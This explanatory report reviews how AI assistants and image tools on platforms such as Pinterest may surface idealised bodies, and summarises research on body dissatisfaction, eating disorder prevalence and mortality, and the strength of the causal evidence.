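# Generative AI, idealised body images and eating disorder risk on lifestyle platforms

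## What are aspirational images, and what do AI assistants on lifestyle platforms do with them?

Aspirational images are pictures people keep because they show something they would like to have or to be, such as a kitchen, a coat, a week of breakfasts or a pair of shoulders. Discovery platforms, which people browse for visual ideas, exist largely to supply them. The best known is Pinterest, whose users save pictures, called Pins, to themed collections called boards. It had 661 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Pinterest reports solid user growth in Q3*), and 57% of its audience belonged to Generation Z, people born roughly between 1997 and 2012.

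Since October 2025 Pinterest has had a generative assistant, an AI system that answers requests by conversing and by finding, creating or editing images. ChannelX (2025), an e-commerce news site, printed sample requests at the launch, including "show me holiday party dresses that fit my style". The request doesn't mention bodies, but shops mostly photograph dresses on models, and fashion models are mostly thin, so the results are likely to show mostly thin women. When a user saves some of these pictures, the saves don't record whether the user liked the sleeves or the model's waist. Recommendations based on them can therefore lead to more dresses or to more thin bodies, even if the user never mentions weight. A board for gym clothes leads to pictures of bodies sooner, because the pictures that sell leggings tend to show flat stomachs and appear near workout plans.

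### Ideals, dissatisfaction and illness

The thin ideal is the cultural standard that treats a very thin body as the most attractive. Men more often compare themselves to a muscular ideal, with a big chest and arms and little fat. Exercise pictures, especially of women, have made a third standard familiar, the "fit" ideal, which is toned, lean and usually described as healthy. The bodies in these pictures are often about as thin as the thin ideal, with some muscle added. Thinspiration means images or text that inspire or pressure people to become very thin, and fitspiration is its fitness counterpart.

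Whether an image is thinspiration depends on its caption, the neighbouring pictures and the viewer's purpose, rather than on its appearance. The same photograph of a thin runner can advertise shoes or be pinned to a board that somebody keeps as a reason not to eat. Software that receives only the photograph lacks this context.

Body dissatisfaction is a negative judgement of one's own body. Researchers measure it either as a momentary state, for instance just after someone has looked at pictures, or as a lasting trait. It is very common and is not an illness. Disordered eating means harmful eating or exercise habits that may fall short of a diagnosis. An eating disorder is a diagnosed illness, and the diagnoses differ from one another more than people commonly assume.

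The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, describes anorexia nervosa as restricted eating that leads to a significantly low body weight, with an intense fear of gaining weight and a distorted experience of one's own body. People with bulimia nervosa binge repeatedly and then try to compensate. People with binge-eating disorder also binge, and are greatly distressed by it, but don't regularly try to compensate. Another category covers serious illness that narrowly misses these definitions, including atypical anorexia, which has every feature of anorexia except the low weight. Someone in a larger body can therefore be dangerously ill from restricting food while appearing to friends or a doctor to be dieting successfully. The manual classifies muscle dysmorphia, a preoccupation with being too small or not muscular enough, under body dysmorphic disorder rather than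 with the eating disorders.

### How common and how deadly eating disorders are

Estimates of how many people have eating disorders depend heavily on which diagnoses are included. The Global Burden of Disease study, the standard international tally of illness, counted 13.6 million people with anorexia or bulimia in 2019. *The hidden burden of eating disorders* (Santomauro et al., 2021) added binge-eating disorder and other specified feeding or eating disorders, and found 41.9 million further cases, about three times the original count.

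More people have an eating disorder at some point in their lives than in any single year. *Prevalence of eating disorders over the 2000–2018 period* (Galmiche et al., 2019) reviewed 94 studies and found average lifetime rates of 8.4% for women and 2.2% for men. The individual studies ranged from 3.3% to 18.6% for women, so these averages are rough estimates.

The sex ratio varies by eating disorder. *The prevalence and correlates of eating disorders in the National Comorbidity Survey Replication* (Hudson et al., 2007), based on a large US household survey, found that 0.9% of women and 0.3% of men had had anorexia at some point. The figures were 3.5% and 2.0% for binge-eating disorder, which is the most common of the three main diagnoses and was linked to severe obesity. A thin teenage girl therefore does not represent the typical patient well. The figures for men are probably too low, because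 most questionnaires cover the wish to be thin and few cover the wish to be bigger.

Disordered eating is even more common among young people. *Global Proportion of Disordered Eating in Children and Adolescents* (López-Gil et al., 2023) pooled surveys of about 63,000 children and adolescents and found that 22% screened positive (30% of girls and 17% of boys). The surveys used a five-question screening test, which identifies people who may need further assessment but does not diagnose them, so the 22% is not an estimate of how many have an eating disorder.

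*Mortality Rates in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa and Other Eating Disorders* (Arcelus et al., 2011), which combined 36 studies, is the standard source for figures on deaths among people with eating disorders. About five in every thousand people with anorexia died in each year of follow-up, nearly six times the number expected among people of the same age and sex. One in five of these deaths was a suicide. For bulimia and the remaining eating disorders, deaths were about twice the expected number. Most of the studies followed patients in treatment, who are likely to be sicker than people who never reach a clinic, so the ratios may overstate the average risk. Still, even half the ratio for anorexia would be high for an illness that mostly starts in youth.

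*Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide* (Solmi et al., 2022) found that about 48% of people with eating disorders fell ill before they were 18, and 82% before they were 25. Generation Z is now between about 14 and 29, so the platforms' audience includes people at the ages when eating disorders usually begin, though this overlap doesn't show how the images affect them.

### Recommending, retrieving, generating and editing

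A platform can show someone an aspirational image in four ways, and it has much more control over the result in some than in others.

Recommending means ranking pictures that already exist. The usual method turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists, and then offers users the images closest to those they have saved. According to PYMNTS's *Pinterest’s AI Push Pays Off in Record Users and Revenue*, every Pin a user sees now passes through a model trained on that user's own saves, searches and boards. The platform's staff and software can inspect, demote or delete a picture before anyone sees it, and they can change the mix of pictures in a feed. Pinterest reports that its body type technology, launched in 2023, uses shape, size and form to identify body types in more than 3.5 billion images. A platform with this technology could show a wider range of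 bodies and detect when a user's feed has narrowed to a single shape.

Retrieval in conversation also draws on existing pictures, but the user asks for them in ordinary language and can keep refining the request. Chain Store Age's *Pinterest pilots ‘visual-first’ AI shopping assistant* explains that Pinterest Assistant draws on the user's saves, boards and collages, and on content from people with similar tastes, for example to find throw pillows that match a living room. This works very well for pillows, but if a user's boards are full of very thin bodies, the people with similar tastes may include people who are ill. Pinterest can still vet each picture in advance, but not the accompanying text, because the assistant writes it anew for each user. That text adds risks that a feed of pictures alone does not carry.

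Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps, guided by a written description, until a picture remains. Each image is new, so no moderator can review it before the user requests it. The company has to control what users see by choosing the training images, declining some requests and running whatever checks it can in the seconds before the image is shown.

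Editing a user's own photo relies on much the same technology, with the photo as an extra input. Users can then compare themselves with a thinner, smoother or more muscular version of themselves. The company can control this by limiting which parts of the photo the software may alter. Pinterest offers a make-up try-on that adds lipstick or eye colour without distorting the face, and it bans fake beauty filters on Pins. A general photo editor that accepts any instruction has no such limit unless its makers add one.

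### Pinterest Assistant and Ask Pinterest

Pinterest announced the Assistant on 30 October 2025. Users could combine voice, text and pictures in one search, and the tool answered aloud while showing images and products (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). At first, only US users aged 18 and over could use a test version. PYMNTS reported that the company extended access to most US users in July 2026, and in a press release of 18 November 2026 Pinterest called the Assistant "fully implemented on iOS in the US". In the same release, Pinterest described conversations over many turns and an experimental full-screen version, and promised "useful guidance" along with the pictures, so the Assistant gives advice as well as search results.

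It is unclear whether teenagers can now use the assistant. The November release gives no age limit, and it neither repeats nor withdraws the adults-only condition set at launch. Pinterest's guidance for parents says that anyone aged 13 or over can have an account in most countries. If the adults-only condition still holds, it relies on the birth date that each user enters on joining. Pinterest requires an age check before a user under 18 can change that date, which stops teenagers who gave their real age from later claiming to be adults, but doesn't stop them from entering a false date when they join.

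Ask Pinterest, announced on 17 June 2026, is a separate app. Retail Dive quotes the company calling it experimental and meant for "more conversational, visual-first and agentic" shopping, where "agentic" means that the software carries out steps for the user. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that it was open to a limited number of people in the United States and that the company intends to use what it learns there in the main app. PPC Land also highlights the tool's memory, which keeps context between sessions for decisions that take several. Pinterest's examples are a dinner party on a budget, a personal gift and a room furnished over time. Changing one's body also takes many sessions, and nothing in this kind of design limits it to the uses Pinterest lists.

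### Canvas, and why its makers keep it narrow

In *Pinterest Canvas*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the image generator they built at Pinterest. People come to the site for things they can buy or copy, and the engineers worry that an invented picture may show a coat that no one sells. They therefore prefer to enhance existing images and mostly avoid generating new ones to answer a search.

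The team designed the system around that preference. They first trained one general model on 2.6 billion pairs of images and text, filtered from more than 17 billion. They then trained copies of it further, each on examples of a single task, so that each variant is easier to control. Two variants are used in advertising. One adds a background to a product photo taken on plain white, and the other extends a picture upwards and downwards to fit Pinterest's tall columns.

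In the background variant, software cuts out the product, the model paints the surroundings, and the software pastes the original cut-out back on top so the model cannot change the product. A scoring model picks the best of several attempts. Two trained reviewers then examine the result separately, and it is marked defective if either objects. Vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, were tested as a cheaper replacement for the reviewers but did not catch subtle defects consistently.

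Both advertising variants also exclude any picture with a person in it, which keeps Canvas away from bodies in its main deployed use. Wang and colleagues list this exclusion among the conditions for choosing pictures likely to benefit, not as a protection for viewers, so a future variant for clothes could drop it without contradicting the paper. They already show the base model editing fashion images.

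Pinterest compared its own system, Canvas, with general-purpose image generators on 996 products, giving every system the same instructions and not picking the best attempts. Canvas left the product free of defects 84% of the time, compared with 75% for Google's Nano Banana and 53% for OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5. Pinterest was testing its own system, and newer general models may well do better. But the general models often altered an object they were supposed to leave alone, and an editor that does this could as easily alter a waist in a photo whose owner asked only for a new jacket. Pasting the original back would prevent this for a handbag, but it is harder for a person in new clothes because the clothes have to fold and hang over the body.

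There is a clear incentive to keep improving pictures, since in live tests the new backgrounds raised the click rate by 18% and the taller pictures raised it by 12.5%. Having two people review each picture is affordable when an advertiser will show it many times, but not when a chatbot makes a new picture for one person in a few seconds.

Pinterest's caution with Canvas does not keep generated bodies off the platform, because users and advertisers upload pictures made elsewhere. After complaints about the amount of AI content, the company began labelling it in May 2025 and added a control for seeing less of it in October, according to Engadget's *Pinterest has its own AI assistant now*. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini generate and edit pictures of people from written requests. Instagram has AI tools that restyle a user's photos, TikTok has one that turns a still photo into a video, and Google's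 shopping service lets people see clothes on a photo of themselves. A user who reaches a limit on one of these services can take the same picture to another.

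## Do idealised images make viewers less satisfied with their bodies?

On average, people are slightly less satisfied with their bodies after looking at idealised images, according to most reviews of the research. Psychologists have tested this for decades, first with magazine models and television commercials, and since about 2012 with photographs from Instagram and Facebook. The reviews agree less on how reliable this average is, which viewers account for it and how long the drop lasts.

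### From picture to dissatisfaction

The usual explanation is that people see idealised images, even when they are only shopping for a dress, and compare their own looks with them. In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people want to evaluate themselves and use other people for comparison when they have no objective standard, as is the case with looks. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Social Media Exposure to Upward Comparison* (McComb and colleagues, 2023) describes two reactions to someone who seems better looking. Viewers may feel similar to the person and think better of themselves, which is called assimilation, or notice how different they are and think worse of themselves, which is called contrast. Gerber and colleagues (2018), who pooled sixty years of comparison research, found that contrast was the usual reaction and that researchers had to prompt people to get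 even weak assimilation. Comparisons are also more frequent on social media. In one study Facebook users made about three in 20 minutes, whereas people make about one a day in everyday life.

After enough comparisons, a viewer may adopt the ideal as a personal standard, which psychologists call internalisation. A person who has internalised the thin ideal can fall short of it when looking in a mirror, even without an image to compare themselves with. The last step is dissatisfaction with their body.

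Researchers disagree about the order of these steps. *Rethinking fitspiration in social media*, which reports an experiment with young Chinese women, puts internalisation first, with repeated exposure teaching women the standard, which then leads them to compare themselves with others. Both versions could be true over months, but in a ten-minute laboratory session people can compare themselves with a picture and hardly have time to acquire a new standard. *Addressing the Negative Impact of Social Media on Body Image* reports that studies consistently find that comparison helps explain the link between social media and body image, while the findings on internalisation are mixed. The short laboratory sessions may be the reason. *Bodies on Display*, a review of 58 studies of girls and young women, repeatedly found the same two processes, along with self-objectification, the habit of looking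 at one's own body as an outside observer would.

### Inside an exposure experiment

Surveys often find that people who use social media more are less satisfied with their bodies. But people who already dislike their bodies may spend more time looking at other people's, so a survey can't show which came first. Researchers use experiments to test whether idealised pictures make people less satisfied. They ask participants how satisfied they feel with their bodies at that moment, often by having them mark a point on a line. They then randomly assign participants to look at idealised pictures or something else for a few minutes, and ask again.

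Castellanos Silva and Steins (2023), in *Social media and body dissatisfaction in young adults*, ran a typical experiment online. They recruited 226 people aged 18 to 40, about four in five of them women, mostly through Instagram, and told them the study was about photography on social media. One group spent three minutes looking at 20 Instagram pictures of slim, athletic women and muscular, shirtless men. The other group saw 20 pictures of women and men who varied in body shape, skin, body hair and physical disability. Body dissatisfaction rose in the first group and fell in the second.

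Part of the gap between these groups therefore came from the second set of pictures making people feel better. This is a general problem with the literature, because the size of the measured harm depends on what the comparison group looks at. Landscapes differ from idealised images in having no people in them, while pictures of ordinary women usually differ in glamour and clothing as well as body size. Bould, Carnegie and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of exposure to bodies of different sizes on perception*, went through the 80 studies in an earlier meta-analysis (a study that pools previous results) and counted 75 that had no control group or used neutral pictures.

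To solve this, they photographed ten women and digitally narrowed or widened the bodies, changing nothing else. Participants rated their satisfaction with their own bodies, did a 15-minute memory task with one version of the pictures, looked at themselves in a full-length mirror and then rated their bodies again. Relative to their first ratings, women who had seen the narrowed bodies ended up less satisfied than women who had seen the others. This happened both in a first study of 90 women and in a second study of 96 women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies. In the second study, average satisfaction on a ten-point scale barely changed after the narrowed pictures (from 3.7 to 3.8) and rose by about a point after the widened ones (from 4.2 to 5.3). The rise alone means little, because everyone also looked in the mirror. The difference between the groups is good evidence that body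 size matters, apart from the models' beauty or the quality of the photograph.

Sceptics also object that participants can guess what the researchers hope to find. Someone who rates her body, looks at twenty models and rates her body again can easily work it out, and she may give the answers she thinks the researchers want. Most experimenters try to prevent this with a vague title or a cover story. Jackson, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *Correlates and Impact of a Thin Ideal Expression From Chinese Social Media*, went much further. They told 205 Chinese women that they were taking part in three unrelated studies, hid the questions about bodies among questions about personality and academic ability, and put a five-minute reaction test between the first ratings and the pictures. Only four women guessed that the study was about reactions to appearance, and none connected the second ratings with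 the first.

With this disguise, the average effect disappeared. Women who saw thin women drawing attention to their thinness were no more dissatisfied afterwards than women who saw the same thin women in a neutral pose, or women of average size. This is a reason to suspect that less careful designs exaggerate the effect. It doesn't establish that guessing explains the effects found elsewhere, because this was a single experiment and no group saw pictures without women in them. In their 2018 experiments, Bould and colleagues secretly weighed how much chocolate each woman ate after the task, which is harder to adjust to please a researcher, and also found no difference between the groups.

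### How large is the average effect?

McComb and colleagues pooled 48 randomised social media experiments with 7,679 participants. They report effect sizes as g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. A negative g means that participants shown people who seemed superior to them scored worse than the comparison group. Across all outcomes, g was −0.24. The effect was largest for body image, at −0.31 (margin of error −0.41 to −0.22), and closer to −0.2 for self-esteem, mental health and well-being.

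If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.31 means that a randomly chosen person from the comparison group has about a 59% chance of being more satisfied than one from the group that saw the idealised content. (This figure comes from dividing 0.31 by the square root of two and looking up the result in a table of the normal distribution.) If the pictures had no effect, the chance would be 50%. The effect is too small to notice in any one viewer, but large enough to matter if it reaches a great many people.

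The true average is probably smaller. Journals prefer positive results, so small experiments that find nothing tend to stay unpublished and are therefore missing from meta-analyses. McComb and colleagues checked for missing studies in three ways. One statistical test suggested there were some, and another did not. A third method estimated that nine were missing, and adding estimated results for them reduced the overall effect from −0.24 to −0.18. With the corrected figure, the comparison between two strangers is 55%. The correction covers all outcomes together, so the corrected effect for body image alone may be somewhat larger.

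Many of the experiments are also too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. *Examining the availability/findability of stimuli employed in social media and body image* describes the 38 studies in another meta-analysis, by de Valle and colleagues. The studies' samples ranged from 47 to 501 people. An experiment with two equal groups needs about 330 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.31, or fewer if the analysis also uses ratings taken before people saw the pictures. With 47 people and no earlier ratings, the chance is below 20%. A statistically significant result from an experiment that small usually overstates the effect, because only an unusually large difference could reach significance.

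Other reviews of social media experiments reached similar findings. One covered 43 experiments with 8,637 participants. Most of the experiments that measured body dissatisfaction found more of it after people viewed idealised pictures, but the experiments differed so much that the reviewers chose not to calculate an average. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of TikTok research, found lower body satisfaction after workout videos, posing videos and videos of thin dancers than after control videos. The reviews of Instagram and Facebook pictures draw on many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

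One of McComb and colleagues' results fits poorly with the theory they were testing, that comparison makes viewers less satisfied. If the theory is right, seeing people who seem worse off should make viewers feel better, so the gap between the groups should be widest when the control group sees such people. Instead, the gap was narrower (−0.16) than when the control group saw neutral content (−0.27). Perhaps any picture of a person prompts viewers to think about their own looks, which would lower satisfaction in both groups. That explanation is hard to reconcile with experiments in which pictures of larger or more varied bodies raised satisfaction, and the question remains unresolved.

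### An average near zero can hide a vulnerable minority

Older meta-analyses, mostly of magazines and television, differ on whether there is an average effect. *The role of the media in body image concerns among women* (2008) combined 77 studies and found an effect on body dissatisfaction of 0.28 standard deviations, close to the social media figure. Ferguson (2013) drew on more than 200 studies and found a correlation of only 0.07 for women in general, or about 0.14 standard deviations. *Media Effects of Experimental Presentation of the Ideal Physique* (Hausenblas, Campbell and colleagues, 2014) covered only 33 laboratory experiments that measured people both before and after they saw the pictures. Body dissatisfaction in those experiments rose by a trivial 0.03 standard deviations, according to Jackson and colleagues, who report the figures from both reviews.

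The 0.03 figure and McComb and colleagues' 0.31 may differ partly because the teams made different comparisons. If the control pictures made people feel better, as they did in Castellanos Silva and Steins's experiment, the before-and-after change in people who saw idealised images will be smaller than the difference between them and the control group.

Both low averages also combine groups that responded differently. Among women who were already dissatisfied with their bodies, Ferguson's correlation rose to 0.26, or about 0.54 standard deviations. Hausenblas and colleagues found that dissatisfaction increased by 0.34 among participants at risk of an eating disorder, while general samples became very slightly more satisfied (−0.03). If one viewer in six were at risk and reacted with an increase of 0.34, and the other five reacted with a decrease of 0.03, the average would be an increase of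 about 0.03 (0.34 × 1/6 − 0.03 × 5/6). A researcher who reported only that average would conclude that the pictures were harmless, although one viewer in six had reacted as strongly as anyone should expect from this literature. The real samples did not divide so neatly, but an average of 0.03 can't rule out harm to a minority.

*Does Media Literacy Mitigate Risk* cites studies in which body satisfaction stayed the same or improved after people saw thin-ideal pictures. A thin woman may be reminded that she resembles the ideal, and a woman who doesn't care much about looks has little reason to react. In Jackson and colleagues' experiment, the groups did not differ on average, but women with more lasting body dissatisfaction became more dissatisfied after seeing the pictures that drew attention to thinness. The other two groups did not show this pattern. The researchers analysed each group separately,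 which gives weaker evidence than comparing the groups directly, but the result is consistent with the older meta-analyses.

People who often compare themselves with others also react more strongly. In *Self-comparison with influencers but not general Instagram use*, Moreno-Padilla and Delgado-Rodríguez (2025) had 327 college women use their own phones to view pictures of fit, thin and plus-size women. The fit and thin pictures lowered the participants' body satisfaction and the plus-size pictures raised it. Both effects were stronger in participants who often compared themselves with influencers, but how much they used Instagram made no difference. If this holds more widely, a platform would learn little about users' vulnerability from how long they spend on it. Castellanos Silva and Steins likewise found that the effect of their pictures depended on how much people tended to compare themselves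 with better-looking others and how far they had internalised the ideal.

The influence of age and sex is harder to judge. McComb and colleagues found that neither made a difference, but three quarters of their participants were female and the average age was 22, so their analysis could easily have missed an effect. *The effect of experimental presentation of thin media images on body satisfaction*, an older meta-analysis, found stronger effects in participants under 19. *Idealized media images and adolescent body image* reports an experiment in which 595 adolescents watched television commercials. Commercials with idealised bodies made girls, but not boys, more dissatisfied with their bodies, though both were in a worse mood afterwards.

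Researchers have studied teenagers least, although they are the group most people worry about. Only two of the 43 social media experiments used adolescents, and only 9 of the 58 studies in *Bodies on Display* included younger adolescents. More than half of those 58 studies came from Australia and the United States, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa or Latin America. About 90% of the participants in the 43 experiments were female, and most of the experiments used undergraduates. McComb and colleagues also excluded clinical groups, so their average does not directly apply to people who are already ill.

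### Fitness, muscle and body positivity

Gruest and Walter (2026) pooled 26 experiments on fitspiration, which has a healthier reputation than thinspiration. The experiments included 6,111 participants aged 18 to 33 in seven countries. The publisher's summary, *‘Fitspiration’ posts may do more harm than good for young adults*, reports that people who saw fitspiration compared themselves with others more, felt worse about their bodies and had more negative emotions than people who saw other content. The results were broadly the same across sex, age and body size, which is some evidence against the idea that only a few vulnerable people react. However, most participants were again women from rich countries.

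The same people reported more motivation to diet and exercise. Gruest, a former Olympic swimmer, argues in Scientific American's *An Olympian scientist explains why online fitness content can be dangerous* that this is no consolation, because the posts encourage people to restrict food and to exercise for a look that even elite athletes struggle to achieve. The motivation also does not reliably lead to exercise. Only three of 18 studies on the question found a link between fitspiration and exercising more, and in one of those three the exercise was compulsive.

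The little research on men fits the comparison theory fairly well. Yee and colleagues (2020) sent pictures to men's phones for a week and asked for ratings after each one. Fitness pictures increased the men's dissatisfaction with their fat and muscles by about one standard deviation, whereas pictures of very thin people reduced it. Most men don't aspire to be very thin, so they may have compared themselves favourably with the people in those pictures. The effects are several times larger than usual, and asking for a rating after every picture makes the study's purpose easy to guess, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

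Body-positive content, which shows bodies of many sizes and encourages people to accept their own, seems to make viewers more satisfied with their bodies. *Impact of body-positive social media content on body image perception* (Jiménez-García, Arias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies, pooled those with suitable data and found that such content improved body satisfaction and emotional well-being. For *Combating weight-stigmatization in online spaces*, Kilby and Mickelson (2025) randomly assigned 326 women and gender-diverse people to watch TikTok videos that were body-positive, body-neutral, hostile to fat people or about travel. The body-positive videos and the body-neutral ones, which encourage people to value what their bodies can do and care less about how they look, were both associated with lower body dissatisfaction and better mood. Men may benefit too. PsyPost's *Fitspiration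 images harm body image* describes an experiment by Rodgers and colleagues in which body-positive posts were better than fitspiration for the body image of both sexes, though the results varied with the format of the post.

These findings have limits that matter for platforms. In two experiments, adding body-positive captions to pictures of thin, attractive women had no benefit, so the bodies shown seem to matter more than the captions. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues (2019), women who saw body-positive posts felt better about their bodies but also thought of themselves more in terms of appearance. A feed that replaces thin bodies with varied ones may therefore still keep users focused on appearance.

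### Minutes, days and weeks

Nearly all of these figures describe how people feel moments after briefly viewing images. In most of the 43 experiments, participants looked at pictures for one to ten minutes. Gruest told Scientific American that a typical fitspiration experiment used roughly 10 to 27 images, which a user can scroll past in a minute. Small drops in satisfaction repeated every day might add up to a lasting change, but they might also fade each time, or people might get used to the pictures.

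The effect partly fades. Among Bould and colleagues' dissatisfied participants who saw the widened bodies, average satisfaction rose from 4.2 to 5.3, then fell to 4.6 a day later. Two years later, Bould, Noonan and colleagues (2020) tested repeated viewing in *Does repeatedly viewing overweight versus underweight images change perception*. They had 93 women do a five-minute memory task twice a day for a week with pictures of bodies that looked underweight, overweight or neither. They had registered their main measure in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. At the end of the week, they found no evidence that the groups differed in how satisfied the women were with their own size.

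The sample was large enough to detect a moderate effect but could have missed one of the usual size. The researchers also made the bodies only subtly thin, so that participants would not guess the study's purpose, and excluded anyone with a history of an eating disorder. Even so, women who had spent the week viewing thin bodies judged other women to be larger, and they made a computer figure thinner when adjusting it to show the body they would most like to have. This could be an early sign of internalisation, or the figure itself may have come to look larger to them, as other women had.

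Other week-long experiments had conflicting results. Casale and colleagues (2019) had people look at the Instagram profiles of attractive strangers for a week, and body dissatisfaction rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation in women but did not change in men. Krug and colleagues (2020) sent women fitness pictures for seven days and found no effect on satisfaction with their weight or muscle tone, and a barely measurable effect on satisfaction with their fitness. None of the 43 experiments exposed people to the pictures for longer than a week.

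## Do such images contribute to eating disorders and self-harm?

The short experiments end too soon to show whether idealised images contribute to eating disorders. A person can feel worse about their body for an afternoon without going on a diet, let alone developing anorexia. Almost everyone with a phone sees idealised bodies and most people never have an eating disorder, so the images alone can't cause one. They could still make illness more likely in some people, or make it last longer.

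### What would count as evidence

Prospective studies come closer to showing cause. Researchers record what people see or how much they use an app, then follow them to find out who develops symptoms. This shows which came first only if the researchers also measure symptoms at the start, since many people have symptoms long before they are diagnosed. Exposure and symptoms may also share a cause. For example, a lonely, anxious teenager may spend more time online and also be more likely to fall ill. Researchers can adjust for such causes only if they measured them.

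Telling a randomly chosen group of people to cut their social media use deals with this problem, because random selection makes the groups similar in other ways. But people who give up an app also give up messages from friends, arguments and late nights, so an improvement can't be attributed to seeing fewer idealised bodies.

A dose-response pattern, in which risk rises steadily with exposure, would also suggest that such images contribute to eating disorders and self-harm. But people who are more ill may look at more images, which would produce the same pattern, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

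Such reverse causation is especially likely with eating disorders, because being preoccupied with food and body shape is part of the illness. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* (Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain, 2026) describes a nine-week study by Strickland and colleagues of 252 female undergraduates. The women with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with TikTok videos about restricting food. Someone may look for such videos because they are ill and also become more ill by watching them.

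Eating disorders also have causes unrelated to media. Doctors in London and Paris were already describing anorexia in 1873. *Genome-wide association study identifies eight risk loci* (Watson et al., 2019) compared the DNA of about 17,000 people with anorexia and 55,000 without it, and found eight regions of the genome associated with the illness. Twin studies attribute roughly 50–60% of the variation in people's liability to anorexia to genetic differences. The rest includes every other difference between people, including luck, so images can't explain all of it. Genes can also act through images. For example, an inherited tendency to worry could lead someone to study other people's bodies more closely, so a high genetic share doesn't rule out an effect of images. Other known risk factors include a higher body weight and other mental illness.

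### Comparison has a stronger link with symptoms than time online

*The association between social comparison in social media, body image concerns* (Bonfanti, Melchiori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies with 55,440 participants. People who compared themselves with others more on social media had more eating disorder symptoms (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect one) and more concerns about their bodies (0.45). *Don’t feel comfortable in your own skin?* (Vlasak, Barth and Augner, 2025) examined social media use rather than comparison. Across 18 studies with 24,384 participants, the correlation between use and body dissatisfaction was only 0.14.

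If both measures follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.14 means that about 54% of people who use social media more than average are also more dissatisfied than average. If there were no link, the figure would be 50%. With a correlation of 0.36, about 62% of those who compare themselves more than average have more symptoms than average.

The difference between the results for comparison and for time online probably comes partly from the questionnaires, although comparison may still do the damage and time online may hardly matter. Constantly comparing oneself with other people is close to being a symptom, so scales for comparison and for eating disorder symptoms partly measure the same thing. *Social Comparison and Its Association With Disordered Eating Symptoms* (2026), a much larger meta-analysis of 305 studies, also covered offline comparison and found a correlation of about 0.4. The link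 was stronger in studies of comparisons about eating and in those using a questionnaire about comparing bodies, eating and exercise, as one would expect if overlapping questions inflate the result.

The type of content people view also seems to matter more than the time they spend viewing it. *The Relationship Between Social Media Use and Disordered Eating in Young Adults*, a review of studies of people aged 18 to 30, found that viewing thinspiration and fitspiration predicted disordered eating more consistently than the other measures. *Time Out*, a review of research on adolescents, found that comparison was linked to body concerns in four studies, while the two studies of passive scrolling found no link.

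It is hard to know which factors a study should adjust for. *Association between social media use, social appearance anxiety, and eating disorder risk*, a study of adolescents, found a correlation of 0.22 between continual social media use and eating disorder risk, but the link disappeared after adjustment for anxiety about appearance and body image. If anxious teenagers simply use social media more, the original link was misleading. But if social media makes teenagers anxious about their looks and that anxiety leads to disordered eating, the adjustment removed the effect the researchers were looking for. A survey done at a single time can't distinguish between these explanations.

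### Following people over time

Longitudinal studies have found weaker links than the experiments might suggest. *Social media, body image, and the question of causation* (2021) pooled both kinds of evidence. In experiments, idealised social media images worsened body image by 0.61 standard deviations compared with content unrelated to appearance, though the figure shrank when the reviewers removed outliers. In ten longitudinal samples with 5,177 people, the correlation between social media use and body image was only −0.08. However, the experiments tested idealised images, while the longitudinal studies mostly measured use of any kind, including chatting with friends and watching cooking videos. If only some content is harmful, measuring all use together will understate the harm.

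*Screen time, problematic screen use, and eating disorder symptoms among early adolescents* (Chu, Ganson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of eating disorder symptoms cited here. It analysed data from 10,246 American children who were 9 or 10 at the start and answered questions about symptoms two years later. After the researchers adjusted for family income, weight, anxiety and several other factors, each additional daily hour of social media at the start was associated with 55% higher odds of fearing weight gain and 28% higher odds of binge eating. About 1.4% of the children reported fearing weight gain, so 55% higher odds would raise that to roughly 2.2%.

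This result doesn't establish a dose-response pattern, because the statistical model assumed that each extra hour of social media multiplied the odds by the same amount. Very few of the children could have used social media for several hours a day at the start, when the average was only about six minutes. Total screen time, which included television and video games, also had weaker links with every symptom, and these are hard to explain by idealised bodies alone. The most serious weakness is that nobody asked the children about symptoms at the start. The researchers had to rely on parents, who may not notice that a child is afraid of gaining weight.

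A stricter method compares each person with themselves, testing whether someone who uses an app more than usual later feels worse than usual. This controls for stable differences between people, including genetic ones. According to Griffiths and colleagues, Maes and Vandenbosch did this with 229 Belgian girls over about nine months and found that TikTok use did not predict later body image, nor did body image predict later TikTok use. Their sample was far too small to detect a modest effect, so the result is weak evidence for or against one.

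Wider research on children also often lacks a baseline. *Digital Media Use and Child Health and Development* (Teague, Somoray and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 153 longitudinal studies, and only about a fifth of the results it collected took account of how children were doing at the start. It found that more social media use went with slightly poorer self-perception, with a correlation of −0.14, and this link held when the analysis included only good-quality studies. There is less research on eating disorders themselves. EMJ's *Social Media and Eating Disorders Review* reports that a 2026 systematic review of young adults found few eligible studies, which differed widely in method, and could not establish causation.

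### Trials of seeing more and seeing less

In one of the few long experiments on exposure, Stice, Spangler and Agras (2001) randomly gave some of 219 adolescent girls a 15-month subscription to a fashion magazine. *Exposure to media-portrayed thin-ideal images adversely affects vulnerable girls* reports no overall effect on body dissatisfaction, dieting or bulimic symptoms. Girls who already felt dissatisfied with their bodies or under pressure to be thin, or who had little social support, got worse in some respects. Subgroup results are less reliable than overall results, but these match shorter experiments, in which people who were already dissatisfied usually reacted most. A monthly magazine also exposes girls to far fewer images than a phone does.

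Newer trials test the effect of reducing social media use. In *Reducing Social Media Use Improves Appearance and Weight Esteem in Youth*, Thai, Davis and colleagues studied 220 Canadian students aged 17 to 25 who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and used social media for at least two hours a day. They asked half to limit their use to one hour a day for three weeks, and checked with daily screenshots from the phones' own trackers, which counted Pinterest along with Instagram, TikTok and others. This group cut its use from 168 minutes a day to 78. On a five-point scale, their satisfaction with their appearance rose from 2.95 to 3.15 and with their weight from 3.16 to 3.32. The other group's scores barely changed.

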